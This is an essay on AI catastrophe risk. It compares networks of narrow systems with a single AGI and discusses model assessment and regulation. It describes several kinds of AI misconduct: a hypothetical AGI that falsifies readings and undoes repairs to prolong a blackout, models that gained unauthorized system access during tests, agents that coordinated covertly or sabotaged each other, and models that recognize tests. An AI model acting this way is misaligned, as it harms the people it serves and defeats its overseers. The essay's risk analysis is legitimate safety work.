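A network can also cause harm without harmful intent, as the German petrol prices showed. An AGI could cause accidents too, but the worst outcomes in its column probably require something that keeps pushing towards them. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that even a neutral goal, such as making a lot of money, would give a highly capable system reasons to gain power and prevent people from shutting it down. Sienicki and Sienicki more cautiously note that the formal results on power-seeking concern optimal behavior in certain mathematical models, and a trained system may not behave optimally.

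How quickly a network causes harm depends on the mechanism. The flash crash took about a quarter of an hour, while German petrol margins began to rise only about a year after stations adopted the software. An AGI could choose its speed. It might prepare slowly over months to avoid attention, then act within hours. People would have plenty of time to intervene during the preparation but might not know they needed to.

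Slow damage to a network is easy to miss even though nobody is hiding it. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives the example of banks that held less and less cash over several decades. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures didn't lead to stricter rules. The loans protected the banks from small shocks, but they also kept people from noticing how fragile the banks had become.

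Both a network of narrow systems and a single AGI are difficult to switch off. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. The owner of a pricing program can turn it off in seconds, but nobody owns the whole market. Dependence makes switching off harder, as with the energy ministry that could no longer plan without its AI adviser. Keep The Future Human predicts that people will hand over more and more decisions to AGI, until turning it off is about as practical as turning off the internet. A tested fallback would solve much of this problem for a narrow program, but it would help less against an AGI that had also copied itself elsewhere.

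### What an account of extinction has to explain

A long series of blackouts and market crashes doesn't automatically add up to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes:

- Extinction, in which no humans are left.
- Irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never restore a viable civilization.
- Permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost all real influence over their future, with no way to regain it.

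Anyone who claims that AI could cause one of these has to say which one. They also have to explain how a system's abilities turn into actions, how the harm becomes large enough, why safeguards don't stop it, and why the survivors can't recover. Evidence for one step isn't evidence for the others. If a society hasn't recovered after ten years, that doesn't prove it never will.

The last step to extinction, killing everyone, is the hardest for a network. People live all over the world, and some of them depend very little on banks or electricity. A cascade of failures spreads only through linked systems, and a grid controller has no goal that would lead it to seek out people the blackout missed. An AGI whose goal required everyone's death would have a reason to seek them out, but a good account of extinction also has to establish whether it would have the means to kill them.

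Sienicki and Sienicki express the role of recovery in a formula. Let P(C) be the probability that AI causes a civilization-scale catastrophe, and Q the probability that people then avoid all three permanent outcomes. The total probability of a permanent outcome is

P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

They don't estimate any of these quantities, but an example with invented numbers shows how much the first term depends on Q. Suppose networks have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and people would avoid a permanent outcome 99 percent of the time. The first term is then 0.1 percent. If an AGI has only a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe but Q is 50 percent, the first term is 1 percent. The AGI would be ten times as likely to cause a permanent catastrophe, even though it would be only a fifth as likely to cause a catastrophe at all.

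The second term covers gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a disaster. People could hand decisions to a single AGI or to thousands of narrow systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh argues that a permanent catastrophe can be either decisive or accumulative. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. An accumulative catastrophe develops through many smaller disruptions, which erode resilience until a shock that society would once have survived causes permanent collapse.

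Erosion can make a society more likely to collapse even if the shocks it faces get no worse. In a simple model, the chance that a shock larger than x occurs in a given year is 2^(−x/10). A society that can absorb shocks up to size 100 then has a 1-in-1,024 chance of collapse each year. If small disruptions halve that limit to 50, the chance rises to 1 in 32.

Kasirzadeh describes a possible accumulative catastrophe in 2040. By then, fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack infrastructure, governments watch their citizens constantly, and almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Society survives these harms, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, people don't believe official information, governments are too busy with domestic problems to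 cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The argument behind this scenario is that economic, political and military systems depend on each other, so damage to one weakens the others. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think this route less likely than the decisive one, but says the hypothesis needs more support, for example from computer simulations.

One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites how quickly disruption spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can become global, but not that it can become permanent. A stronger reply might be that a regional collapse leaves functioning societies elsewhere that can send help, while a global one might not. That reply would still need a further argument for why the survivors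 could never rebuild.

Vredenburgh's reading of Kasirzadeh comes close to the view that a network can cause only accumulative catastrophes and an AGI only decisive ones. On that reading, decisive risks come from agents, or groups of agents acting together on purpose, who have central control over something like a nuclear arsenal. Accumulative risks resemble a financial crisis, which no single bank creates. The risks from a collection of narrow controllers with different owners are clearly accumulative in this sense.

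But Kasirzadeh's definition of a decisive catastrophe requires only that the event be abrupt and large enough, and a network connected to weapons could cause such an event. Suppose one country's warning program mistakes a satellite launch for a missile, and another program raises the alert level in response. The rival country's programs detect the change and raise their own alert level, which seems to confirm the false warning. Commanders on both sides have minutes to decide. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automation can shorten the time for checking and political judgment, and that a war could start this way without any AI system deciding to start one. Because the destructive power would come from the weapons, a network's greatest possible harm depends heavily on what people connect it to.

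An AGI could also cause an accumulative catastrophe, for example by giving advice that slowly makes a country dependent on it. Kasirzadeh's own scenario mixes the two types. The damage accumulates through many systems, but the final shock is an orchestrated attack, which someone or something has to plan.

### First, likeliest and worst

Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in everything else, because AI progress has been uneven. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, similarly warn that capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a fair test of how much AI helps attackers has to compare people who use AI with similar people who use ordinary sources, and that good answers to biology questions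 don't prove that anyone could do the work in a laboratory.

In an interview with Markowitz, the philosopher Susan Schneider describes the "megasystem problem", in which AI systems influence and train one another and collude in ways that nobody anticipates. Schneider considers losing control of a megasystem far more plausible than a single AI going rogue, and harder to monitor because no single system is at fault.

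The Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of agents, makes the first of these claims more credible. It supports the second less strongly, because OpenAI had an early warning and didn't act on it adequately. Schneider also predicts that superintelligence will emerge from linked "savants", systems that are brilliant at some things and very poor at others. This is harder to accept without an explanation of what would coordinate the savants. Most of the harm networks have done so far involved no collusion, so looking for a hidden common purpose could distract people from failures that don't have one.

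Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about a system that can outthink everyone who tries to stop it. *The Problem*, an essay from their institute, attributes the extreme danger to AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific and military ones. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes a fictional scenario from their 2025 book, in which a superintelligence explores many routes to power before it designs and releases a highly contagious virus that seems mild. Blocking one route would not have stopped the system, because it would have tried another. A network of narrow controllers doesn't search for alternatives this way, which is the best reason to think it threatens fewer people.

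In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't think controlling a superintelligence's goals is impossible. They fear that people won't get a second try, whereas the pioneers of flight could learn from each crash. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the same book, Collier objects that the book doesn't fully explain its premises. The step from "better at planning than any human" to "able to defeat all humans together" needs more explanation than a single story.

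Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* tries to make the case with weaker assumptions. It rules out advanced nanotechnology, superhuman manipulation and runaway self-improvement, and argues that speed, memory and better strategic planning would be enough to make a hostile system dangerous. Such a system wouldn't have to be general enough to write poetry or fold clothes, as long as it had the abilities that matter in a competition for resources. Its surroundings would matter too, since a system confined to a small data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. If this is right, planning ability predicts the worst dangers better than generality does.

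All three positions could be correct. Transformer's claim is about which harm will come first, Schneider's is mainly about which loss of control is most likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares's is about which outcome would be worst.

### The same blackout with two causes

A hypothetical power failure shows how the two dangers can look the same at first and then diverge. A region imports 2,600 megawatts of electricity over four identical lines. Each line switches off if it carries more than 900 megawatts. Three lines can carry 2,700 megawatts, so the region can lose one line and still import all 2,600.

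Suppose narrow controllers cause the blackout. On a hot evening, a forecasting program underestimates demand, so a pricing program lowers the price of electricity. Charging programs respond to the low price by starting to charge 80,000 electric cars at once. Each car draws 5 kilowatts, which adds 400 megawatts in total. The four lines now carry 750 megawatts each, well within their limits, but three lines could no longer carry the whole load. Then a line fails in the heat. The other three would have to carry 1,000 megawatts each, so they switch themselves off. The region's own power stations can't meet the demand alone, and they shut down too.

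Suppose that an AGI wants to keep the region without power and has gained control of the charging programs. It waits for a hot evening and starts charging the same 80,000 cars. When a line fails, the rest follows as before. The measurements from the lines could be identical in both cases, so engineers might be unable to tell which had happened.

The difference appears when the engineers try to restore power. They restart a few power stations and reconnect one district at a time. In the cascade, the cars in the first district begin charging again and the district goes dark a second time. Nothing in the cascade is trying to defeat the engineers, though the second blackout might look like sabotage. The programs do the same thing at every attempt, so the engineers can find the cause and ask the charging company to block them. That problem then stays solved, but others may get worse in the meantime.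 Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a communications failure can delay repairs, which in turn prolongs the communications failure.

The AGI would expect them to block the chargers and could have prepared another way in. It could falsify the readings they rely on, use convincing messages to send repair crews to the wrong place, or wait until a repair was finished and then undo it.

A simple model gives a sense of how much this matters. The restoration has ten stages, and the engineers attempt one a day. In the cascade, a failed day achieves nothing. With the AGI, every failed day also undoes the last completed stage, if there is one. The average time to restore power is then:

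| Chance that a day's work succeeds | Cascade | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 days | 16 days |
| 60% | 17 days | 40 days |
| 40% | 25 days | 800 days |

The AGI hardly delays repairs when they usually work. But if it undoes stages of the repair more often than the engineers complete them, a blackout that would have lasted less than a month lasts more than two years.

The engineers could improve their chances by cutting the equipment's data links and operating the switches by hand, which would remove most of the AGI's access. This works only if the switches still have handles and someone still knows how to use them. A region that had gradually given up both to save money would have suffered the kind of erosion Kasirzadeh describes, and would be much more vulnerable to a planner.

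Not knowing the cause is also dangerous. The engineers may take an attack for an accident and restore the connections the AGI needs. After an accident, they may suspect an attack and spend days checking every device while hospitals run out of fuel for their generators.

### An AGI would probably be a network too

In practice, the two columns of the table overlap. If the electricity company replaced the program that schedules its controllers with a general agent, its network would gain some ability to plan, even without any new connections.

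An AGI would probably also run as multiple copies. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a developer can run another copy of a model without training it again, given enough hardware and supporting software. An AGI's developer would want to serve many customers at once, each with their own instructions and tools, and customers would connect their copies to each other to get work done. The AGI would then be vulnerable to cascades and common-cause failures, like any other network, while keeping its own strengths.

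The copies might not act as one planner. Their coordination may be unreliable, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, and copies that work for rival companies could work against each other. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) distinguishes a world with one dominant AI from worlds in which a few AIs, or almost infinitely many, compete. Copies of one model could produce any of these, depending on whether they share goals and can communicate. If the copies did share the goal of keeping the region dark, the developer would have to find all of them, including any on computers it doesn't control. Other customers would also urge it not to switch off the copies that ran their hospitals and banks.

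## What an assessment of single models misses

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, then rate the overall risk. These tests assess the model on its own, but in the flash crash and the German petrol market the harm depended on how programs reacted to each other. An AGI that ran as thousands of copies could also be dangerous in ways that no test of one copy would reveal, for example if the copies worked together or all failed at once.

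### How Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 together in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organizations have to apply for Mythos, which has weaker restrictions on biology and hacking. Anthropic published its assessment in a long document called a system card.

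Anthropic sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and judges whether a model has crossed them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a biology exercise in which people worked on a task with the model's help. Of the 16 participants whose task involved viruses that infect bacteria, 13 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biology threshold.

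METR (2026) tested how well the model does AI research. METR found that it did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it was unlikely to be able to automate the research fully. METR worked without payment and approved the final summary, which Anthropic had a chance to edit.

The behavior tests cover cheating during training, reactions to impossible tasks, escapes from sandboxes, honesty and much else, but the model often recognizes that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, internal readings indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behavior, so it's hard to know how far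 to discount the reassuring results.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions, as low, a judgment based on many pieces of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the case for earlier models through a series of claims, such as that strong hidden abilities are unlikely and that the known misalignment should do little harm. For the version before Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had raised the rating from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

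Anthropic has considered groups of agents. Part of the system card apparently deals with them, since Mowshowitz discusses that part under the heading "The Anti-Swarm". Before the release, Zhang and colleagues also used an early version of the model, under several layers of safety controls, to run the team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But those agents were all copies of one model with one owner. A customer might connect Mythos 5.2 to another company's booking agent, an old pricing program and a bank, and no developer can know about all such arrangements at release.

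### What one new link can add

The risk that connection adds is the risk of the network minus the risk that the same systems would carry apart:

added risk = R(systems with their links) − R(same systems without the links)

R can be any measure of risk, such as the expected loss per year, as long as it is the same on both sides. The difference can be negative, because links can make systems safer. If the assessor treats a shared supplier as a link, the added risk includes common-cause failures.

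Suppose two hospitals each use 50 agents to manage beds, staff and supplies. A fault in one agent can spread to all the others in the same hospital, but the two hospitals' systems aren't connected, so it can reach at most 50 agents. The hospitals then link the agents that track their blood stocks so that they can share spare blood. A fault can now reach all 100 agents. The models haven't changed, so tests of each model give the same results as before.

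The greatest possible reach is only a ceiling. To see how much risk the link adds, suppose that each hospital has a 1 percent chance per month of a fault that starts there and stops all 50 of its agents. The effect then depends on how often a fault crosses the new link:

| | No link | Link passes on 10% of faults | Link passes on every fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest reach of one fault | 50 agents | 100 agents | 100 agents |
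| Average number of agents stopped per month | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Chance that both hospitals stop in the same month | 0.01% | 0.21% | 1.99% |

If the link passes on a tenth of faults, the average hardly changes, but the two hospitals are about 21 times as likely to stop in the same month. This matters a great deal if each hospital is supposed to take the other's patients in an emergency. An assessor would probably approve the link if they measured risk by the average, but might not if they measured it by joint failures.

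### Why nobody can test every combination

The obvious remedy is to test systems together. With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 45 pairs for 10 systems and 4,950 for 100. A determined laboratory could manage 4,950 tests. But 100 systems also form 161,700 groups of three, and the number of groups of two or more is

2ⁿ − n − 1

Ten AI systems can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. A hundred can form about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a laboratory that ran a billion tests a second would need roughly 40 trillion years to test each group once. People can also connect the same systems in different ways. Ten systems have 45 possible links between pairs, each of which may or may not exist, so they could form 2⁴⁵ different networks, or about 35 trillion.

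Testing only small groups of agents would miss harms that appear when many act at once. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents set up programs that each tried to get their jobs accepted 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. If a service could handle 1,000 requests a second (an invented figure), it could cope with 33 such programs, but a 34th would overload it. Tests with 33 or fewer programs would not reveal the problem.

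### Mapping the network

An assessor can instead look for features that make a network dangerous, starting with its most connected nodes. Counting links is a crude way to find them. If every agent in the two hospitals is linked to the 49 others in its hospital, the two agents that track blood stocks have 50 links each, only one more than the rest. Counting routes works better, because there are 2,500 ways to pair an agent in one hospital with an agent in the other, and every route between them crosses the new link between the two blood-stock agents.

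An assessment detects only the links that its assessors have identified. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests that had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but it had overlooked another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained the fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

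Agents can also create links that nobody intended. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. A test of one agent can therefore turn into a test of several without the tester knowing.

A list of shared suppliers can reveal where a common-cause failure might start. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. The list also has to include each supplier's own suppliers. Suppose 100 clinics buy scheduling software from five companies, with 20 clinics per company. A mistake by one company could affect 20 clinics, but if four of the companies use the same underlying model, a flaw in that model could affect 80. Companies may not want to disclose which model they use.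 Even a complete list shows only which clinics might fail together, not how likely that is.

An assessor could also track the share of messages that one AI system sends to another without a person reading them. Anthropic thinks interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well. A rising share would be a useful sign that fewer people are in a position to notice mistakes. But it is a poor measure of danger because messages differ so much in importance. The 2.4 million requests in the queue experiment achieved almost nothing, while a single message can authorize a large payment.

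### Observing systems together

Developers could measure correlated errors with tests they already run if they shared each model's answer to every question, not just its total score. The more questions two models both get wrong, the worse one would be as a backup for the other.

Copies of the same model can behave very similarly. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a game, 18 gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. Comparing models' answers can't detect harm that arises when systems react to each other, because each model answers alone.

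Simulations with many agents can reveal this kind of harm. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same server software. Each had instructions to use a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. An agent working alone would have had no rivals to sabotage, so the sabotage was entirely an effect of the network.

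Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The most capable models often locked the other agents out before making peace, so greater ability didn't simply make agents more peaceful.

Groups can also reach worse decisions than one agent would. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, while groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time and groups of other models 17 to 36 percent.

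Simulations like these can reveal unexpected problems, but they can't show how often those problems will occur in real networks, which also contain people, old programs and other companies' models. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes the simulation, and the 43 percent figure for Mythos 5.2 suggests this is a serious limitation.

A staged rollout tests a new model in the real network. The developer gives the model to a few customers, watches for trouble, and expands access if there is none. If some customers connect their agents and similar customers don't, the difference in how much trouble the two groups have is a direct estimate of the risk that connection adds. The split between Fable and Mythos doesn't work as a staged rollout, because it controls who gets the weaker safeguards, not how quickly use of the model grows.

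The early stages of a staged release can miss harms that arise only when many people use a system. In German areas with two or three petrol stations, margins rose only if every station adopted pricing software. If a developer had first supplied a random tenth of stations, both stations would have had the software in only about 1 percent of two-station towns. Supplying whole towns would have been a better test, but the first stage would have had to last more than a year because margins took that long to rise.

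Cascades are hard to catch for a similar reason, because a fault can keep spreading only if R, the average number of other systems each faulty system passes it to, is above 1. Suppose that only the new model passes the fault on, and that R would be 1.2 if every customer used it. When half the customers have the model, R is 0.6 and a fault affects 2.5 systems on average, including the one where it started, which looks harmless. R passes 1 when about 83 percent of customers have the model, near the end of the rollout. The developer could predict this by recording how many other systems each fault reached, but not by counting faults alone.

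### Four levels and five patterns

Two classifications of systemic risk, the risk that a whole social or technical system fails, might help an assessor decide where to look. Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which it can arise:

1. One model that many products use. If a leading language model is biased, for example, the bias can affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
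2. Several models that fail in step.
3. A model that is part of a large platform. The chatbot Grok, for instance, produced intimate images of people without their consent at scale on the social network X.
4. A model that is part of an institution, such as a police force that relies on biased predictions when it allocates resources.

The levels are most useful for working out who has the necessary information. A developer can count the products that use its model for the first level, but it would need rivals' test results for the second, a platform's records for the third and an institution's records for the fourth. The levels are less useful for choosing a measurement. The second level includes both models that independently make the same mistake and agents whose failures are coordinated, and comparing test answers would detect only the shared mistakes.

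In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) construct two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare, and identify five patterns that can emerge without anyone designing them. Four arise in the grid scenario: trading agents that act as a herd and make prices volatile, tacit collusion, chaotic markets, and communication that the agents develop themselves. The fifth is implicit social scoring in the welfare scenario.

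An assessor can test for some of these patterns. For herding, one could check whether agents place the same orders within the same minute, and for tacit collusion, whether prices rise only where all the sellers use agents. Using a variety of models should reduce herding, but it might not prevent chaotic markets, which in the scenario come from interactions between different kinds of agents.

Scenarios can't show how likely any of this is. Darius and colleagues also argue that systemic risks always depend on the domain, so a checklist for an electricity grid would need many changes to suit a clinic.

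### Is network risk too vague to measure?

Some critics think systemic risk is too vague to be worth assessing. Hacker and colleagues, who want to define it better, cite Griffin's complaint that the EU's AI Act combines technical risk, social risk and uncertainty in a way that is hard to measure. They also cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who point out that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can model systemic risk in legitimate but incompatible ways, with no principled way to choose between them. Others warn of "risk theatre" that gives an appearance of control. If these critics are right, a developer could spend months on a network study that would never stop a release, while the biology tests that might stop one were understaffed.

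This is a strong objection to any single score for network risk, since nobody can calculate the added risk of connecting Mythos 5.2 to the economy. It is much weaker against the separate measures. The number of products that depend on one model and the share of questions that two models both get wrong are as definite as a score on a biology test. Financial regulators have made a similarly broad concept usable by tying it to fairly explicit mandates and sets of indicators.

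Assessments of single models are also less exact than they may look. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's decisions about its risk categories are ultimately based on "vibes", but thinks most of them are good and disputes only the one on AI research. Sienicki and Sienicki note that there is no agreed scale for AI systems' capabilities or for people's ability to control them.

Whether network measures would displace useful tests depends on the measure. Sharing answers question by question takes very little effort, and a list of suppliers is mostly paperwork. Large simulations, however, need computing power and specialists that other tests also use. Dropping biology tests to make room for simulations would be a mistake, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even on a laptop with no connection. The priorities are different for a petrol station's pricing program, because testing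 it alone a hundred more times would not show what happens when the station across the road installs one too.

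## Where supervision should focus

Finding a danger doesn't reduce it unless someone has the power to act on the finding. Supervision means that a developer, an operator or a government watches, limits and corrects AI systems. It can happen in four main places, and each makes different problems easier to catch.

| Place | Catches best | Tends to miss | Main costs | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
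| The model and its developer | Dangerous abilities, harmful goals, flaws that many products share | Harm from the way different owners' systems react to each other | Expert testing, delayed releases | Developers, national regulators |
| Links and shared services | Cascades, runaway markets, unplanned coordination | Harm by a single system, anything outside the supervised network | Fees, delays, lost privacy | Platform and market operators |
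| Points where output becomes action | Large or irreversible acts, whatever led to them | Slow harm from many small, ordinary acts | Delays, staff time | Banks, utilities, laboratories |
| People who act on AI advice | Bad advice that an independent check can expose | Events too fast for people, flaws that nobody can see | Slower decisions, duplicated work | Any organization that uses the advice |

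### The model and its developer

Lawmakers have concentrated on the companies that build the most advanced "frontier" models, for good practical reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts their number at roughly five. A regulator can send inspectors to five companies, but not to every business that connects a model to something else. Responsibility is also clearer, because if a model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, the company that trained it can retrain or withdraw it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage their models' risks.

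The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "systemic risk" but defines the term more narrowly than most people who study networks do. It means a risk that comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread through the products that use them. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

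The Act's duties fall on one provider at a time, although its preamble mentions cascades, including a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. A provider has to consider how customers will use its model, which could include connecting it to other companies' agents, but it has no access to those companies' systems. These rules would not cover German petrol stations' pricing programs, because those programs are specialized. A hundred connected models that each took 10²⁴ calculations to train would all be below the threshold.

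US state laws have a different gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a "single incident". California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A thousand separate failures that each caused $2 million in damage would total $2 billion without reaching the threshold. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, leaves out the single-incident condition.

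Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed much stricter rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details of the five principles that Amodei wants in legislation:

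1. Developers assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee.
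4. A "speed limit" prevents AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. For example, a much more capable new model might have to wait before it could help to build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

All five principles apply to frontier developers, and none covers interactions between different companies' agents. The embedded evaluators would probably help most with networks, because they could see how agents interact inside a company. An outside evaluator might have objected when OpenAI let the evaluation of its agents continue after the June alert, although an objection achieves little if nobody is required to act on it.

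The three main proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026 also concentrate on developers. None of them is law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in how much they demand:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent organizations would do the testing.
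- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organizations, but a developer would need approval before it released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

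Hashim and colleagues mention no rule in any of the three on interactions between different companies' systems, though their comparison is short and may have left one out. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act comes closest. It might have made OpenAI pay for the attack on Hugging Face, and it would give developers a reason to test how their agents treat other people's systems. But if two companies' trading agents push a price down together while each follows its instructions, neither has done anything unintended, and it's hard to say which developer should pay.

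Campaigners' proposals have the same gap. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations sent the Senate a letter that cited a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and asked for binding standards and mandatory, independent audits of models. These measures suit the Hugging Face attack quite well, because the agents were all running at one developer, but they would do much less about a group of agents with fifty owners.

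Even for the dangers it suits, supervision of developers depends on how well people carry it out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble or failed to act on them. Government testers may have too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement can be only as effective as the capacity of CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, allows. Suppose five companies each release six models a year and one team needs a month to test each model. Testing them all would take 30 months of work, but two teams can do only 24 in a year, so the agency would either fall further behind every year or start testing less thoroughly.

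It also matters who writes the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Karpf was replying to a September essay. In November, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one careless company can endanger the public. So they agree that outside rules are needed. Karpf's worry still applies to the details of those rules, since a company that helps set a threshold knows which of its own models would be above it.

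### Markets with gates

Tomašev and colleagues, who expect general ability to emerge from groups of agents, propose supervising the links. Agents would do business in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. For example, a shop's purchasing agent that needs someone to deliver 500 chairs would go through these steps:

1. The shop registers its agent. The agent gets an identity that nobody can forge and that leads back to the shop as its legal owner. Any agents that it creates are registered to the shop too.
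2. It looks for a delivery agent with a good reputation. Agents that have broken trust lose access, and an agent that wants high-stakes work has to deposit a bond, which it forfeits if it behaves maliciously or negligently.
3. The two agents make a deal, and their decisions go into a permanent record that investigators can search if something goes wrong.
4. The payment leaves the market through a monitored gateway, perhaps after a person has approved it.
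5. If activity suddenly speeds up or one group of agents takes over most of the computing power, automatic circuit breakers raise fees or slow the agents down. In a serious case, they pause everything that isn't essential until someone has found the cause.

A completely closed market would be the safest, but people outside it would get nothing from it. Every opening that lets the market do something useful in the outside world could also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "leakage problem". They prefer a partly closed market in which someone defines and monitors every opening.

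Such a market would be good at stopping fast cascades. A five-second pause was enough to interrupt the flash crash of 2010. Its records would also let assessors see how agents are linked, which they now have to piece together, and might reveal a group of agents that had begun to solve problems none of them could solve alone.

The safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues propose would be much worse at stopping slow harm than sudden harm. A circuit breaker that looks for sudden changes wouldn't react to petrol margins that rise over a year. They also want to search the records for signs of price-fixing, but programs can match each other's prices without exchanging messages. If competitors could read the records, that could even help their programs match prices, as German petrol stations' compulsory price reports do. Overseers need detailed records, but other sellers can do without most of that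 detail.

The bonds depend on how often the market catches wrongdoing. Suppose cheating earns an agent's owner G, the chance of getting caught is p, and an owner who is caught loses both the gain and the bond. Cheating doesn't pay if the bond is larger than

G × (1 − p) / p

If cheating earns $1,000 and the market catches half of the cheats, a bond of just over $1,000 is enough to deter cheating. If it catches one in ten, the bond has to be more than $9,000, which a small honest business may be unable to afford. Bonds also work only on those who care about money, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

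### What the market would cost and who would run it

Some of the costs are useful in themselves. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction to discourage agents from flooding a service with requests. At a tenth of a cent per request, an agent that made a hundred requests would have paid 10 cents, but the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's queue experiment would have cost $2,400, or about $20 per accepted job.

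Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so it may lose customers to one that skips them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let careful agents charge more. That requires buyers who are willing to pay for safety. It also requires someone who can judge the risk of a complex task in advance, which they admit isn't always possible.

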